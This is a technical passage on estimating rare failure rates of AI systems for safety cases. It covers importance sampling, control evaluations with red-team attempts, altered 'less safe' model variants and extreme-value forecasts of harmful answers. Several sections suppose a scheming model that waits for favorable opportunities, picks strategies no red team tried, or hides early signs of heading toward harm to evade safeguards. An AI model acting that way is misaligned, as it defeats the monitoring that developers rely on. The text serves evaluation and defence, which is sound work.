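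Testers can also give the mixture a separate component for each way the system can fail. Owen mentions work on an electrical grid that used about 5,000 such components, but he adds that such a mixture covers only the failure mechanisms "that we know of". Engineers can list the ways a grid can fail because they know how its parts connect, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

### A demonstration on trained agents

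In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) gave an early demonstration of importance sampling on agents trained by machine learning. They used two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. Each episode began from a randomly chosen track shape or standing pose. Choosing a starting point took much less computation than running the agent, so the researchers wanted to run it only from the starting points most likely to lead to failure.

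The agents failed too rarely for anyone to learn which starting points were likely to lead to failure. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. It had fallen much more often earlier in training, so Uesato and colleagues used the records of those falls to train a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting point. They then drew starting points from the ordinary distribution, kept each one with a probability that rose with its predicted risk, and ran the agent only on those they kept. To correct for this selection, they weighted each failure in inverse proportion to the probability of keeping its starting point.

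| Simulated agent | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, guided testing | Episodes for a reliable estimate, random testing | Episodes for a reliable estimate, guided testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Each figure for finding a failure is the median, over five agents, of the average number of episodes needed. An estimate counts as reliable here if it falls within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. For the humanoid, random testing needed about 3,100 times as many episodes as guided testing to find a failure, but only 34 times as many to produce a reliable estimate. The gap makes sense because estimating the failure rate requires covering every way of making the agent fall, while finding a failure requires only one.

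The method also helped the researchers choose between agents. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions against each other. The version selected by guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

These results are convincing because the researchers measured the true failure rates, running the car for five million episodes and the humanoid for 20 million. They also argue that their estimates could not have been so consistent if the guided tests had badly neglected some kind of failure, because an occasional failure of that kind would have had a huge weight. This is good evidence when one can repeat the whole evaluation many times and compare the estimates with the true rate. But a developer who runs one evaluation could miss the neglected kind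 of failure, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that with limited samples their method would then often underestimate the risk.

The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to the final version's failures. Earlier failures were an imperfect guide even for the humanoid. When the researchers reran the starting poses that had caused falls in training, one of the agents handled all of them but still fell from other poses. The assumption is much more doubtful for a scheming model. A robot falls because it can't keep its balance, and a clumsier version probably falls from similar poses. But a weaker language model's mistakes may reveal very little about when a more capable one would deliberately cause harm.

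The approach has worked well for language models' ordinary mistakes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on school math problems with varied names and numbers. The mistakes were highly concentrated on particular values. For example, about 82% of one model's failures on a problem involving colored balls occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Learning to sample failure-prone values more often gave the same precision as uniform sampling with up to 156 times fewer model runs.

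However, they needed some failures to learn from. If a round of sampling turned up none, the proposal distribution did not change, and the paper leaves out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to estimate reliably. The failure rates in the study were mostly between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. A safety case that needs a rate of one in 100 million involves failures at least 10,000 times rarer than most of these, and a tester might never see the first one.

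### When the red team supplies the attempts

In all these studies, the system produced its own failures. In the control evaluation that Korbak and colleagues describe, the failures come from a red team's deliberate attempts, so the test measures only how often attempts succeed. If the three failures in the earlier example were leaks by a red team's model, the weighted figure of 10 would be the expected number of leaks from a deployed model that attempted one on every sensitive task and was allowed to continue after being caught.

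To predict harm from a real model, the developer has to include an attempt rate *a*ᵢ in the stratified formula, so that each type of task contributes *w*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the success rate. The developer can get *w*ᵢ from usage records and *s*ᵢ from the control evaluation, but has to assume *a*ᵢ because the evaluation doesn't measure it.

This product also ignores that a failed attempt can expose the model. Suppose a deployment offers *N* opportunities, and the model makes an attempt at each with probability *q*. An attempt causes harm with probability *m*. With probability *c*, the safeguards detect it before it does harm, and the developer ends the deployment. Otherwise, the attempt fails unnoticed and the deployment continues.

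On any one opportunity, the chance of harm is *qm* and the chance of detection is *qc*. The chance that neither happens is *r* = 1 − *q*(*m* + *c*). For harm to happen first on the third opportunity, for example, neither can have happened on the first two, so the probability is *qm* × *r*². The chance of harm at any point before detection is the sum over all the opportunities:

*qm* + *qmr* + *qmr*² + … + *qmr*^(*N* − 1) = *qm*(1 − *r*^*N*)/(1 − *r*).

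Since 1 − *r* is *q*(*m* + *c*), this simplifies to

[*m*/(*m* + *c*)] × [1 − (1 − *q*(*m* + *c*))^*N*].

The right factor is the chance that the model either causes harm or gets caught during the deployment. The left factor is the chance that the outcome is harm, given that one of the two happens.

The table illustrates the formula with invented values. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time (*m* = 0.02), and the safeguards catch it 78% of the time (*c* = 0.78). The last two columns show the chance of harm if detection stops nothing, which is 1 − (1 − *qm*)^*N*.

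| Attempt rate per opportunity | Detection ends deployment, *N* = 1,000 | Detection ends deployment, *N* = 100,000 | Detection stops nothing, *N* = 1,000 | Detection stops nothing, *N* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 1.4% | 0.02% | 2.0% |

With an attempt rate of one in 1,000, making the deployment 100 times longer raises the risk only from 1.4% to 2.5%, because the safeguards will almost certainly have caught the model long before the end. If catching the model does not prevent further attempts, the risk in the longer deployment is 86%.

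When detection ends the deployment, the risk is at most *m*/(*m* + *c*), whatever the attempt rate. This holds even if the model varies its attempt rate or waits months before its first attempt, provided that *m* and *c* are the same for every attempt. A developer can therefore use *m*/(*m* + *c*) as an upper bound without guessing how often a scheming model would act.

It also makes the required number of episodes manageable. Suppose the developer wants to keep the risk over the whole deployment below 1% and treats the 78% detection rate as known. Then *m* can be at most about 0.8%, and by the rule of three, about 380 independent attempts without a success would support that bound. When nothing stopped a deployment of a million uses, the same 1% limit required 300 million clean trials. This is probably the best statistical reason to think that a control evaluation with a few hundred episodes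 can provide useful evidence about a long deployment.

The measured values also have sampling error. If the 2% came from six successes in 300 attempts, its 95% upper bound would be just under 4%, and the long-run risk could be nearly 5% even if the detection rate were exactly right.

### What the deployment formula assumes

The bound depends heavily on detection ending the deployment immediately. Many copies of an agent may be running in parallel, and people take time to investigate an alarm. If the attempt rate is one in 1,000 and another 10,000 opportunities pass between the first detection and the shutdown, the model would make about ten more attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 18%, which would raise the long-run risk from 2.5% to about 20%. A developer who restarts the system after each detection without fixing the cause gives the model a new chance each time. Ten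 such deployments, each with a 2.5% risk, have a combined risk of about 22%.

The formula also treats all attempts as equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that attempts always succeed on one especially favorable opportunity in 50 and always fail on the rest. A red team that chose opportunities at random would measure a success rate of 2%. But a model that could recognize the favorable opportunities and wait for one would succeed on its first attempt, and *m*/(*m* + *c*) would be 100% for its attempts. To get a valid bound, the developer needs the value of *m*/(*m* + *c*) for the most favorable opportunities that the model could identify.

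Attempts may not be independent, either. In the invented example, 20% of them fail without anyone noticing, and a model that learned from those failures could do better on its next try. Attempts can also share a weakness in the safeguards. If there is a 2.5% chance that the safeguards can't detect the model's strategy at all, and a 97.5% chance that they catch it every time, the long-run chance of at least one harmful event is still about 2.5%. But if the safeguards can't detect the strategy, nothing ends the deployment, and with an attempt rate of one in 1,000 the model would make around 100 attempts over 100,000 opportunities. The formula gives the probability of a first success, not how much harm might follow.

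Errors in the assumed frequencies matter most when the model is unlikely to make even one attempt. The risk is then roughly *N* × *q* × *m*, so underestimating the number of opportunities or the attempt rate tenfold means underestimating the risk tenfold. Once the model is almost certain to have made several attempts, the same error hardly changes the result. A cautious developer can avoid relying on either number by using the long-run bound from the start.

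### Strategies that nobody tried

Because the success rate depends on the strategy, a red team usually tries several, and a cautious developer extrapolates from the one that worked best. This is conservative for the strategies tested. Suppose a red team runs 100 episodes of each of ten strategies, and every strategy has a true success rate of 2%. The highest measured rate would typically be 4% or 5% by chance alone.

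The statistics don't support concluding that the worst result leaves a comfortable margin for strategies that nobody tried. The developer can infer one strategy's success rate from its sample of 100 episodes, but can't infer the success rates of untried strategies in the same way, because the ten strategies are the ones a particular red team thought of in the time it had, not a random sample.

Even if the red team's ten strategies were a random sample, the highest success rate among them would be a poor upper bound on what a scheming model could achieve. Suppose that every possible strategy has a different true success rate and that the red team measures its ten perfectly. The chance that one more random strategy would beat all ten is 1 in 11, or about 9%. But if a scheming model could consider another 100 random strategies and pick the best, the chance that its choice would beat all ten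 would be 100 in 110, or about 91%. That strategy might be only slightly better, and the ten results aren't enough to estimate the difference without a further assumption about how success rates vary between strategies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Their results also depend on the team's members and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Running more episodes of the same ten strategies would measure those ten more precisely, but for strategies that nobody tried, the developer has to rely on the safety case's claim that the red team draws out the model's full ability to do harm.

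## Estimating rare outputs by sampling from altered models

Oversampling changes which tasks a model receives, but a model can also fail by chance on a fixed prompt. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far, so the same prompt can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. A test that samples one response per prompt can't distinguish an elicitation probability of zero from a probability of 1 in 10,000.

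In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers at New York University and Columbia University measured how much such a test misses. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without trying to get around the safety training. For each request, they took one response by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 responses at random. A separate model judged which responses were harmful.

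| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the percentage of requests that drew at least one response graded harmful in 10,000 tries. A request with an elicitation probability of only one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing a harmful response in that many tries. Grading errors add up in the same way, so a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would cause 63% of safe requests to be counted. The grader probably did better than this, at least on Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms are equally likely on every request, that model's figure of 17.9% implies at most about one false alarm in 50,000 responses. The grader could still have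 done worse on the other models.

### Weighting by the probability of the whole response

Brute-force sampling took more than three million responses per model. To get similar estimates with fewer responses, the researchers used importance sampling with a less safe variant of the model as the proposal distribution. They made the variant by steering the original, which means adjusting its internal activity while it runs.

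The weights come from the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. The probability that the original model writes a response *x* of *T* tokens is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it:

*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*_*T* | *x*₁, …, *x*_(*T* − 1)).

The variant's probability *q*(*x*) is a product of the same form. As before, the tester adds up the weights *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of the harmful responses and divides by *n*, the number of samples.

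Suppose the variant answers a request harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 50,000 times more likely under the variant than under the original. If 500 of 1,000 answers sampled from the variant are harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is 500/(1,000 × 50,000), or one in 100,000. A tester who instead drew 1,000 samples from the original would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

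These invented weights are all equal, whereas real ones vary. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives a formula that separates the two sources of error. If *r* is the share of the variant's responses that are harmful, and *D* is the variance of the weights of those harmful responses divided by their squared average, then

Var(*p̂*)/*p*² = [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]/*n*,

where *p* is the elicitation probability. The first term shrinks as the variant becomes more harmful. The second grows as the variant's harmful responses become less like the ones the original would have written. In the example, *r* is 0.5 and *D* is zero, so the standard error is about 3% of the estimate. If *D* were 100, it would be about 45%.

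### Mixing the variant with the original

A strongly altered model produces plenty of harmful responses, but it may give almost no probability to some responses that the original would write. If one of these is sampled, its weight will be enormous. The New York and Columbia researchers limited this by mixing the two models at every token. With a mixing share *α*, the probability of the next token is *α* times the original's probability plus 1 − *α* times the altered model's. The ratio of the original's probability to the mixture's can then never exceed 1/*α* for a single token.

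This keeps the weights finite but not necessarily small, because the token ratios multiply. With a mixing share of 0.1, each token's ratio is at most 10, so the limit for a 100-token response is 10^100. Defensive sampling, which mixes whole episodes, caps the weight of each episode at 10.

The researchers also had the variant write only the opening of a response and the original model write the rest. The ratio is exactly 1 for every token the original writes. If the variant writes five tokens with a mixing share of 0.1, the largest possible weight falls from 10^100 to 100,000. This works well if the first few tokens largely determine whether the answer will be harmful.

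The researchers then had to choose three settings: the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the point at which the original model takes over. The ideal proposal distribution would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model's harmful responses. Nobody can sample from it directly, since that would require already knowing how the original model's harmful responses are distributed. The researchers instead drew responses from variants with randomly chosen settings and weighted the harmful ones to reflect the original model. They then picked the settings that made those weighted responses most probable, using a tenth of the requests, and applied these settings to all of them.

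In their comparisons, the variant chosen this way had the smallest error for every model. But a kind of harmful response that none of the variants produced has no influence on the choice.

### How well the estimates matched brute force

Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the researchers concluded that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. They also tried the method on flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading prompts for each. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, with a larger advantage for flattery, the rarer behavior.

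The comparison is least informative where failures are rarest. It leaves out requests for which brute force found no harmful response (26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B). When brute force found exactly one harmful response in 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and still fall inside it.

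The method also produces estimates far too small to confirm by brute-force sampling. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, it estimated Phi-4's elicitation probability at 5 × 10⁻¹². For a reworded version of the same request, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. The researchers used ordinary sampling to confirm that rewordings with high estimates produce harmful answers sooner. If the 5 × 10⁻¹² estimate is correct, they would have had to sample about 200 billion responses to expect a single harmful one.

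### When the variant misses one kind of failure

A hypothetical example shows one reason to distrust very low estimates. Suppose a model can give a harmful answer to a certain prompt in two ways. In mode A it answers in English, with probability one in a million. In mode B it answers in French, with probability one in 100,000. The elicitation probability is the sum, 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A less safe variant gives the harmful answer in English 20% of the time but never in French.

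In 1,000 samples from the variant, the tester sees about 200 harmful answers. If each has the same weight, 10⁻⁶/0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁶, the estimate is 200 × 5 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, or one in a million. This is 11 times too low, and more samples would only bring the estimate closer to one in a million.

None of the usual warning signs appear. The variance formula gives a standard error of about 6% of the estimate, so the tester would report a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 in a million. The effective sample size looks high because the weights are equal. Another common check is whether the weights of all the responses, harmful and harmless, average 1. Missing mode B lowers that average only to 0.99999, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

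It hardly helps if the variant can produce mode B but almost never does. If it does so once in 100 million responses, the coverage condition holds and the estimator is unbiased. But each mode B answer then has a weight of 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁸ = 1,000, so a single one among 1,000 samples would push the estimate up to about 100%. The chance of that is one in 100,000. In almost all other runs, the tester sees no mode B answers and gets an estimate of one in a million with a narrow interval.

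*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* makes the same point, warning that observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". A tester can look for a missing mode directly by sampling from the original model, but would need about 300,000 ordinary responses for a 95% chance of seeing mode B even once. Getting direct evidence that no mode as common as one in 100,000 is missing therefore requires the sampling that the method was supposed to avoid. Sampling from several variants made in different ways would take less compute and might reveal other modes, though the variants could all miss the same mode.

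*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often stories from a small children's-story model have a toxicity score above a threshold. With the steered-variant method, the average estimate was within about 3% of a reference value from ordinary sampling. The paper then lowers the threshold to include milder stories and reuses the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the estimate was 58% too low, and a related method that also steers generation toward the event gave an estimate 61% too low. This coverage failure occurred because the altered distributions had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely reached the milder ones.

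Liu and colleagues could have fixed this by choosing a new variant, because they knew they had changed the definition. A safety tester has no similar sign that a new variant is needed. The danger is greatest when the variant differs from the original in one respect, such as how readily it refuses. Sampling from that variant should reveal failures that occur when the original, by chance, doesn't refuse, but it might not reveal failures with other causes, such as deliberate sabotage by a scheming model.

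### Training the proposal without examples of the failure

Choosing the steered variant requires harmful responses, which are hard to find if they are very rare. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, researchers at Columbia Business School avoided this problem by training the altered model on a substitute signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. For example, to make a particular word appear more often, they raised its probability at every step, whether or not it had appeared yet. They used a penalty to keep the altered model close to the original, and strengthened the penalty whenever the observed weights became too uneven.

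They tested the method on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In most events, one chosen token appeared in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. These events seem far removed from safety, but they have accurate reference values, which the other studies lack, even when they are as rare as one in a billion. At each step, the original model gives a probability that the next token will be the chosen one. Adding up these probabilities until the token appears gives an unbiased estimate from every output, including the vast majority that never contain the token. For the rarest events in the longest GPT-2 outputs, the standard error of the reference value was under 1%.

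Judged against these references, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, for events in 50-token outputs. Ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Including the computation used to train the proposal, the method required about 950 times less computation than ordinary sampling.

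The gains were much smaller for events that can happen in more ways. When an output had to contain three given words in any order, the method reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, for an event with a probability of about four in a million. For the most common of these events, with a probability of about one in 150, training the proposal made the method use roughly 150 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. Harmful behavior can happen in many more ways than these events.

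The substitute signal also brings back the problem of mode B. If it favors only some of the ways an event can happen, the penalty can't recover the rest. In the researchers' realistic example, an agent gains elevated permissions and then deletes important data. They suggest rewarding the delete command alone, since every such failure includes it. The proposal distribution would then waste samples on harmless deletions, but it would be less likely to miss a route to the harmful ones.

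### Extrapolating between two models

In logit path extrapolation, another method from 2026, the tester blends the logits of the original model and a less safe variant. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The tester measures how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extends the trend to the unblended original. If compliance fell from 10% to 1% to 0.1% over equal steps, and the original were two more steps away, the forecast would be 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The method assumes that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in a straight line, a pattern that its developers observed but did not derive.

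They tested it on Qwen 3 4B, using harmful requests that the model never complied with in 100 tries. They asked whether the method could distinguish requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 tries from those that never did. It matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, although their version of importance sampling drew only from the variant, without the mixing that keeps the weights from growing too large.

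This test measures ranking. The score is the chance that a request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second, so dividing every estimate by 1,000 wouldn't change it. A developer can use a good ranking to decide which prompts need more testing, but a safety case needs the probability itself, and this result doesn't establish that the probabilities are right. Extrapolation would also miss mode B. Blending in more of the variant makes the English answer more common but not the French one, so extrapolating would give an estimate of roughly one in a million.

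### Sampling only from the original model

Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of an altered one, using a method called weighted ensemble sampling. They start many responses, pause them at intervals, and group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They then add copies of responses in promising groups and remove some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

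Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look promising. The method could make 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and keep 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196. If ten of the promising copies end in the event and nothing else does, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.4%. Because the original model writes every continuation, the estimate is unbiased no matter how the tester groups the responses. In the experiment with the lowered toxicity threshold, most versions of the method gave estimates within about 2% of the reference.

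The efficiency gains were modest. On a story prompt with a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, while grouping by toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. A single run of the best version had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, larger than the probability it was estimating. The steered-variant method did worse than ordinary sampling in this test, with a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ compared with the roughly 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ expected from ordinary sampling with the same number of responses. The reference probability is also a rough estimate, based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

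Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests. With 1,024 samples, the steered-variant method's average error was between 31% and 129% in three categories, compared with 14% to 26% for their own method. They developed a competing method, and they did only five runs per category. The true rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, so 1,024 ordinary samples would have contained between about three and 39 harmful responses, and neither method is really necessary. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the 10-to-20-fold reduction in samples carries over to other prompts and settings.

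An unbiased method can also miss mode B in a particular run. If the French answers don't look promising early on, the method makes no extra copies of them, and most runs will contain none. But here the tester hasn't made them rarer than they were.

### Testing models through prompts alone

The methods that use an altered model need access to the original model's internal workings or at least its token probabilities, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. Weighted ensemble sampling needs neither if it groups unfinished responses by a score such as toxicity, but it is then generally less accurate, and the tester must still be able to resume an unfinished response. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and responses. It varies the prompt and has the model always choose the most likely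 token, whereas the other methods keep the prompt fixed and let the response vary.

Their method, RareTrap, estimates the probability of a rare event using a series of easier thresholds. To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long response, the tester starts with random prompts, keeps those with the longest responses, generates similar prompts whose responses also pass the new length threshold, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three thresholds, and a fifth of the last batch reaches the target length, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The researchers applied RareTrap to ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 responses.

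These figures do not measure failure rates in ordinary use, because RareTrap builds its prompts by picking random points in another model's numerical representation of tokens and taking the nearest token to each. The estimates vary considerably with the model that supplies the representation. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The method also needs a score that rises gradually toward the failure. Response length is such a score, but an agent's decision to leak a password may have no obvious intermediate stages to score.

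### Judging an estimator by its errors

The choice of error measure can decide which of these methods looks best. Squared error penalizes an estimate 11 times too high 121 times as heavily as one 11 times too low, so it can make a method that misses most of the tail look good. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, the largest improvement over ordinary sampling in squared error was for the event with the worst estimates, which were mostly far too low. The researchers switched to counting how many factors of ten separated each estimate from the true probability.

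Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure that lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *p̂*, the penalty is

∫ (*t* − *p*)/(*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, taken from *p* to *p̂*.

Here *α* sets the balance between penalties for overestimates and underestimates, and is unrelated to the mixing share. The small number *ε* keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, as is common for rare events. Ignoring *ε*, the measure is squared error when *α* is 0. When *α* is 1.5, it penalizes an 11-fold overestimate and an 11-fold underestimate equally, and when *α* is 2, it penalizes the underestimate about five times as much as the overestimate.

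The paper's experiments use random prompts and a fixed way of choosing the next token, as in an earlier comparison by Wu and Hilton. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the new method beat the strongest existing one on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the existing method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer writing a safety case has good reason to prefer heavy penalties for underestimates. But evaluators can calculate any of these penalties only for events whose true probability they know.

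### Which rates have been checked, and on what tasks

The table compares the four methods that hold the prompt fixed.

| Method | Reported saving over ordinary sampling | Rarest events with a usable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Steered variant | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | About 1 in 10,000, harmful answers |
| Logit path extrapolation | Up to 30 times fewer responses | About 1 in 100,000, harmful answers, ranking only |
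| Iterative unalignment | Over 800 times less computation on GPT-2 for events rarer than 1 in 10 million | About 1 in a billion, appearance of a chosen token |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | About 2 times fewer samples | About 1 in 80,000, toxic stories |

Among these methods, only iterative unalignment has matched known values near one in 100 million, the rate needed for a 1% risk over a million uses. It did so for single tokens in short outputs from small models. For harmful answers, the known values go no lower than about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, so an estimate of one in 100 million would require extrapolating to a rate at least a thousand times lower than any that has been checked.

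None of these papers tests long agent episodes, although control evaluations consist largely of them. The experiments use single responses, and the longest outputs in the iterative unalignment tests were 50 tokens. In principle, the weighting also works for long episodes. The probabilities of a user's replies or a tool's outputs are the same whichever model is acting, so they cancel, and the tester needs only the ratios for the tokens the model wrote. But the simulated users and tools would have to be realistic.

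Long outputs pose a larger difficulty, because each token multiplies the weight by another ratio. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models typically differ by about 10% on a token's probability. The effective sample size after *T* tokens is then about *e*^(−0.01*T*) times the actual number of samples. This fraction is 61% for 50 tokens and about 0.005% for 1,000 tokens, so a tester would need roughly 22,000 episodes of 1,000 tokens to get as much information as one equally weighted sample provides. Agent episodes can run to many thousands of tokens.

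A tester could keep the importance weights manageable by having the altered model write only a short stretch of each episode and the original model write the rest. This makes failures that begin in that stretch more likely but leaves other failures as rare as before, so the tester needs to know where in an episode the failure would start. Weighted ensemble sampling doesn't require multiplying probability ratios, but it needs an early sign that an episode is heading toward harm, which a scheming model would have a reason to hide.

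## Forecasting the worst case from the largest observed risks

A developer who has estimated the elicitation probabilities of a thousand test queries still has to predict what will happen over the next hundred thousand in deployment, some of which will probably be more dangerous than any in the test. The method that Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published in February 2025 extrapolates from the most dangerous test queries to the most dangerous ones in deployment. It can be used even if the model never misbehaves during the test, because elicitation probabilities differ between queries even when the model refuses them all.

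### From ten scores to a forecast

The developer first estimates the elicitation probability *p* of every test query, either by repeated sampling or with one of the cheaper methods for a single query. The probabilities can differ by many factors of ten, so Jones and colleagues convert each one to a score,

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, a probability of 1% has a score of −1.53, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37.

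The developer then ranks the scores and estimates how rare each one is. By a common convention, the *i*-th highest of *m* scores counts as one that a share *i*/(*m* + 1) of all queries would exceed. This share is the survival probability *S*. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of *S*:

log *S* = *aψ* + *b*.

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer queries exceed a higher score. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for *ψ* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds,

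*ψ*ₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*,

and exp(−exp(−*ψ*ₙ)) converts this score back to a probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 queries and the fitted line gives a score of −2.5 for one query in 100 (an elicitation probability of about one in 195,000) and −2.2 for one in 1,000 (about one in 8,300). The score rises by 0.3 each time the queries become ten times rarer, so it reaches −1.6 for one query in 100,000. The developer would convert this score back to a probability and forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit the behavior about 0.7% of the time, although the worst test query did so only about once in 8,300 samples.

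The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of enough draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log *S* is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this type because of an analogy with training. A language model's prediction error falls as a power law with more training, and searching through more queries for the worst one is a bit like optimizing for longer. The analogy gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't prove it, so the main evidence for the method is how well its forecasts perform.

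### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities, including the worst-query risk and the behavior frequency. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* deployment queries. In a case like the example, they forecast it to be 0.7%. The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They forecast it by finding where the line reaches that threshold. In the example, about one query in 175,000 would have an elicitation probability above 1%.

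The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behavior when the model answers each query once. Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation, drawing most of the elicitation probabilities from the test results and the rarest ones from the fitted line. In the example, the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 9%, much higher than the worst-query risk, because many queries with smaller probabilities contribute to it. A safety case that limits the chance of any failure during a deployment therefore needs the aggregate risk, not just the worst-query risk.

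### How the forecasts performed

The main experiments concerned misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries seeking the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would give one specific sentence containing the answer, which they could calculate without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

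The table compares the method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and estimates that distribution from all the test queries instead of the top ten. It gives each method's average log error, which is the average number of factors of ten between the forecast and the true value. It also includes a second set of experiments, on misaligned choices.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
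|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behavior frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better than the log-normal fit in every row, but a log error of 1.7 still means a forecast is off by a factor of about 50. For misuse, the line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The line's average log error fell from about 2.0 in tests of 100 queries to 1.3 in tests of 1,000.

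Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. The others could be far off. In the most similar setting with a published average, which used 1,000 test queries, the average log error was 1.2. If 86% of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the other 14% must have been off by a factor of about 300 or more on average.

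Measuring the probability of one sentence misses every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. They forecast the worst-query risk among at most 10,000 queries with an average log error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about three. This is encouraging, but the worst queries in this experiment often had high elicitation probabilities, which left little room for the risk to grow.

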